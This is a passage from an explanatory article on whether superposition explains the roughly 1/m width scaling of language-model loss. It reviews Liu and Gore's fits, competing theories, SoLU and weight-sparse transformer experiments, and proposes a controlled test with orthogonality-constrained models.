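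Liu and Gore tested a formula with these two terms plus a term for limited training and a constant. They fixed the exponents at their theoretical values instead of fitting them, so a good match shows that the theory is consistent with the data but does not measure the exponents. For Pythia, they fitted the width term, the depth term and the constant to only six models, and they acknowledge that the results for width and depth are less conclusive than those for training time. The Chinchilla data cover more model shapes and support the formula better. In a third family, Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so their effects cannot be separated by fitting.

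### Other explanations for the same exponent

A width exponent near 1 could also arise without superposition. In that case, the toy law gives an exponent of α − 1 when there are very many features, where α is the exponent of the feature frequencies, so an α of 1.9 would give 0.9. Liu and colleagues reject this explanation for language because they measured α ≈ 1. But they measured it on tokens, and the features inside a model may have a different distribution. Their argument against orthogonal storage thus depends on the same naive mapping as their evidence for overlap.

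Other theories don't need overlapping features. In one, many parts of the network perform the same task with independent errors, and averaging their outputs reduces the loss in inverse proportion to the width. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies to networks with more parameters than the task requires, which may not describe language models. A related statistical argument gives a 1/m law when the model grows but the dataset stays fixed. Theories in which a network fits a smooth surface underlying the data predict exponents that depend on the data, so they could also match 0.9 with suitable data.

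Liu and Gore concede that each of these theories may be right in its own regime. Their main argument for fixed exponents is that the same exponents fit several families of models. This is evidence for the superposition account, but the models all learn mostly from ordinary text, so a theory in which the data determine the exponent might also predict similar values (own inference). Training on very different data would be a better test. Liu and colleagues expect models to improve faster with width in specialized domains where a few features are much more common than the rest.

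Language models also may not be wide enough for the 1/m law to apply. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, the law held only in layers wider than about E log(n/E), where E of the n features are active at once. If tokens are the features and one is active at a time, this critical width is about 11 dimensions, and every language model exceeds it. But for a hidden layer with a million features, the critical width is about 900 if 100 are active at once and about 6,900 if 1,000 are (own calculation). A layer with 4,096 dimensions would exceed the first figure but not the second, and below the critical width the toy theory predicts that the loss depends only weakly on width. Nobody knows which figure is closer for real models. Forbidding superposition would also matter much less below the critical width, because the loss ratio there is at most about 2.

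The models are not recent. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Qwen2.5, the newest of the four original families, dates from September 2024. All the fits use dense models. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and models that reuse their layers to keep the same exponents and change only the coefficients, but they do not test this. The 2026 follow-ups, including the work on the critical width, share researchers with the original study, so the results still need independent replication.

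On balance, the loss of the dense language models tested falls roughly as 1/m. The evidence that superposition causes this is suggestive, since the exponent was close to the toy model's prediction and remained close when the fits included depth.

### Attempts to train models without superposition

The exponents above describe ordinary models, which have no limit on superposition, so they don't give the loss of an orthogonal model. No published experiment seems to have measured that loss in a language model. Several experiments have pushed language models towards single-purpose neurons, but none imposed the same constraint as the toy models.

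Anthropic's SoLU models of 2022 replaced the usual activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's value by a softmax over the layer's neurons, so strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. With an extra normalization step after the activation function, the models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size. The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%.

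The researchers warned that the network may still keep some features in superposition, because the normalization step can scale weak activations back up. The apparent large gain in interpretability, with almost no increase in loss, therefore reflects the effect of a new activation function, and the loss under a strict ban could be much higher. Even a complete ban on several neurons firing together might not improve interpretability, since a cross-entropy loss can favour neurons that respond to several unrelated tokens.

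OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025, constrain the connections instead. Training forces most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. When the researchers isolated the parts needed for simple tasks, these were smaller and easier to understand than the corresponding parts of dense models with a similar loss. Sparser weights made the models less capable, but increasing model size improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

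A model with sparse weights can still use superposition. Storing two features in opposite directions on one neuron takes two non-zero weights, as does giving each its own neuron. Orthogonal features also don't require sparse weights. The two orthogonal features rotated by 45° in the earlier example have four non-zero weights instead of two (own calculation). A model's loss under a limit on its non-zero weights could therefore be higher or lower than its loss under an orthogonality constraint.

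There is also some evidence that encouraging superposition helps language models. Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, which keeps hidden states and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1 and performs better than a standard architecture. Their own training rule pushed toy networks towards strong superposition in a similar way. They suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, but caution that it might change only the coefficient of the scaling law. nGPT may also perform better for reasons unrelated to superposition, such as more stable training (own inference).

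Even if the toy prediction were correct, it would apply to only part of a language model's loss. Liu and Gore estimate that, at the best balance of model size and data for a given amount of computation, limited data, width and depth contribute to the loss in the ratio 3:2:1. Width then accounts for a third of the loss that better training and larger models could remove. If a ban on superposition multiplied that third by five and left the rest unchanged, the removable loss would grow by a factor of about 2.3 (own calculation). The ban might also slow training, as it did in the toy models.

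### A decisive test

A direct test would be to train pairs of models at several widths, one ordinary and one with superposition forbidden, and compare how their losses fall as width grows. Depth should stay fixed so that only width changes from one pair to the next. Both models in a pair would need the same data and separately tuned learning rates. They would also have to train until their losses level off, because orthogonal networks learn rare features late.

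The output layer is the easiest place to start, because we know the tokens and their frequencies. In the constrained model, each of the m most frequent tokens would get its own direction, orthogonal to the rest, and every other token would get a row of zeros and a bias. Both models would have to omit the usual normalization before the output layer, because it would restrict the scores the constrained model could produce.

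When a dropped token comes next, the constrained model can still predict that the next token will be one of the dropped ones, but it can predict which one only from their overall frequencies. This adds about 10 nats to the loss on that token, so forbidding overlap can add at most about 10 nats times the share of dropped tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with frequencies proportional to 1/i, the toy law gives the following predictions.

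| Width m | Token occurrences left out | Upper limit on added loss, in nats per token | Share left out, relative to m = 512 | 1/m law, relative to m = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40% | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 34% | 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 2,048 | 28% | 2.9 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 22% | 2.3 | 0.55 | 0.125 |
| 8,192 | 16% | 1.7 | 0.39 | 0.0625 |

*Own calculations. The limits assume that the earlier layers can compute the required scores.*

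The actual increase would be smaller, because an ordinary model is also uncertain about which rare token comes next. The experiment would test whether overlap between token directions is as valuable as the toy law predicts, but not whether the same is true of features in the hidden layers.

Testing the hidden layers is harder because we do not know their features. Without a list of features, every model would satisfy the constraint, because we can describe any layer's activations with m orthogonal directions by calling each neuron a feature (own inference). The experimenter therefore has to know in advance which properties of the input count as separate features.

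Artificial text could provide such a list. One could generate text from, say, 50,000 hidden properties with chosen frequencies and train small language models on it. In the constrained models, an additional loss would train each neuron in one chosen layer to match the value of one of the m most frequent properties. Small deviations from these values could still carry information about other properties, so the experimenter would also have to check that a separately trained decoder could not recover those other properties. Otherwise, features might remain in superposition unnoticed, as may have happened in the SoLU models.

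With artificial text, an experimenter could also vary the frequency exponent α, which is impossible with natural language. For 50,000 features and widths from 128 to 2,048, the share of feature occurrences that an orthogonal layer leaves out falls as width increases, with an average exponent of 0.23 at α = 1 and 0.56 at α = 1.5 (own calculation). With superposition, the toy law predicts an exponent of about 1 in both cases. Values of α near 2 would be less useful because the orthogonal layer's exponent would also be close to 1.

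If the constrained models' exponent rose with α as predicted while the ordinary models' exponent stayed near 1, that would be strong evidence that superposition causes the 1/m law. The gap between the two losses at each width would then directly measure the excess loss. If both losses fell as 1/m at every α, overlap between features could not be the reason for the law. A gap much smaller than predicted would be harder to interpret, because the layer might be below its critical width or later layers might recompute the missing features.
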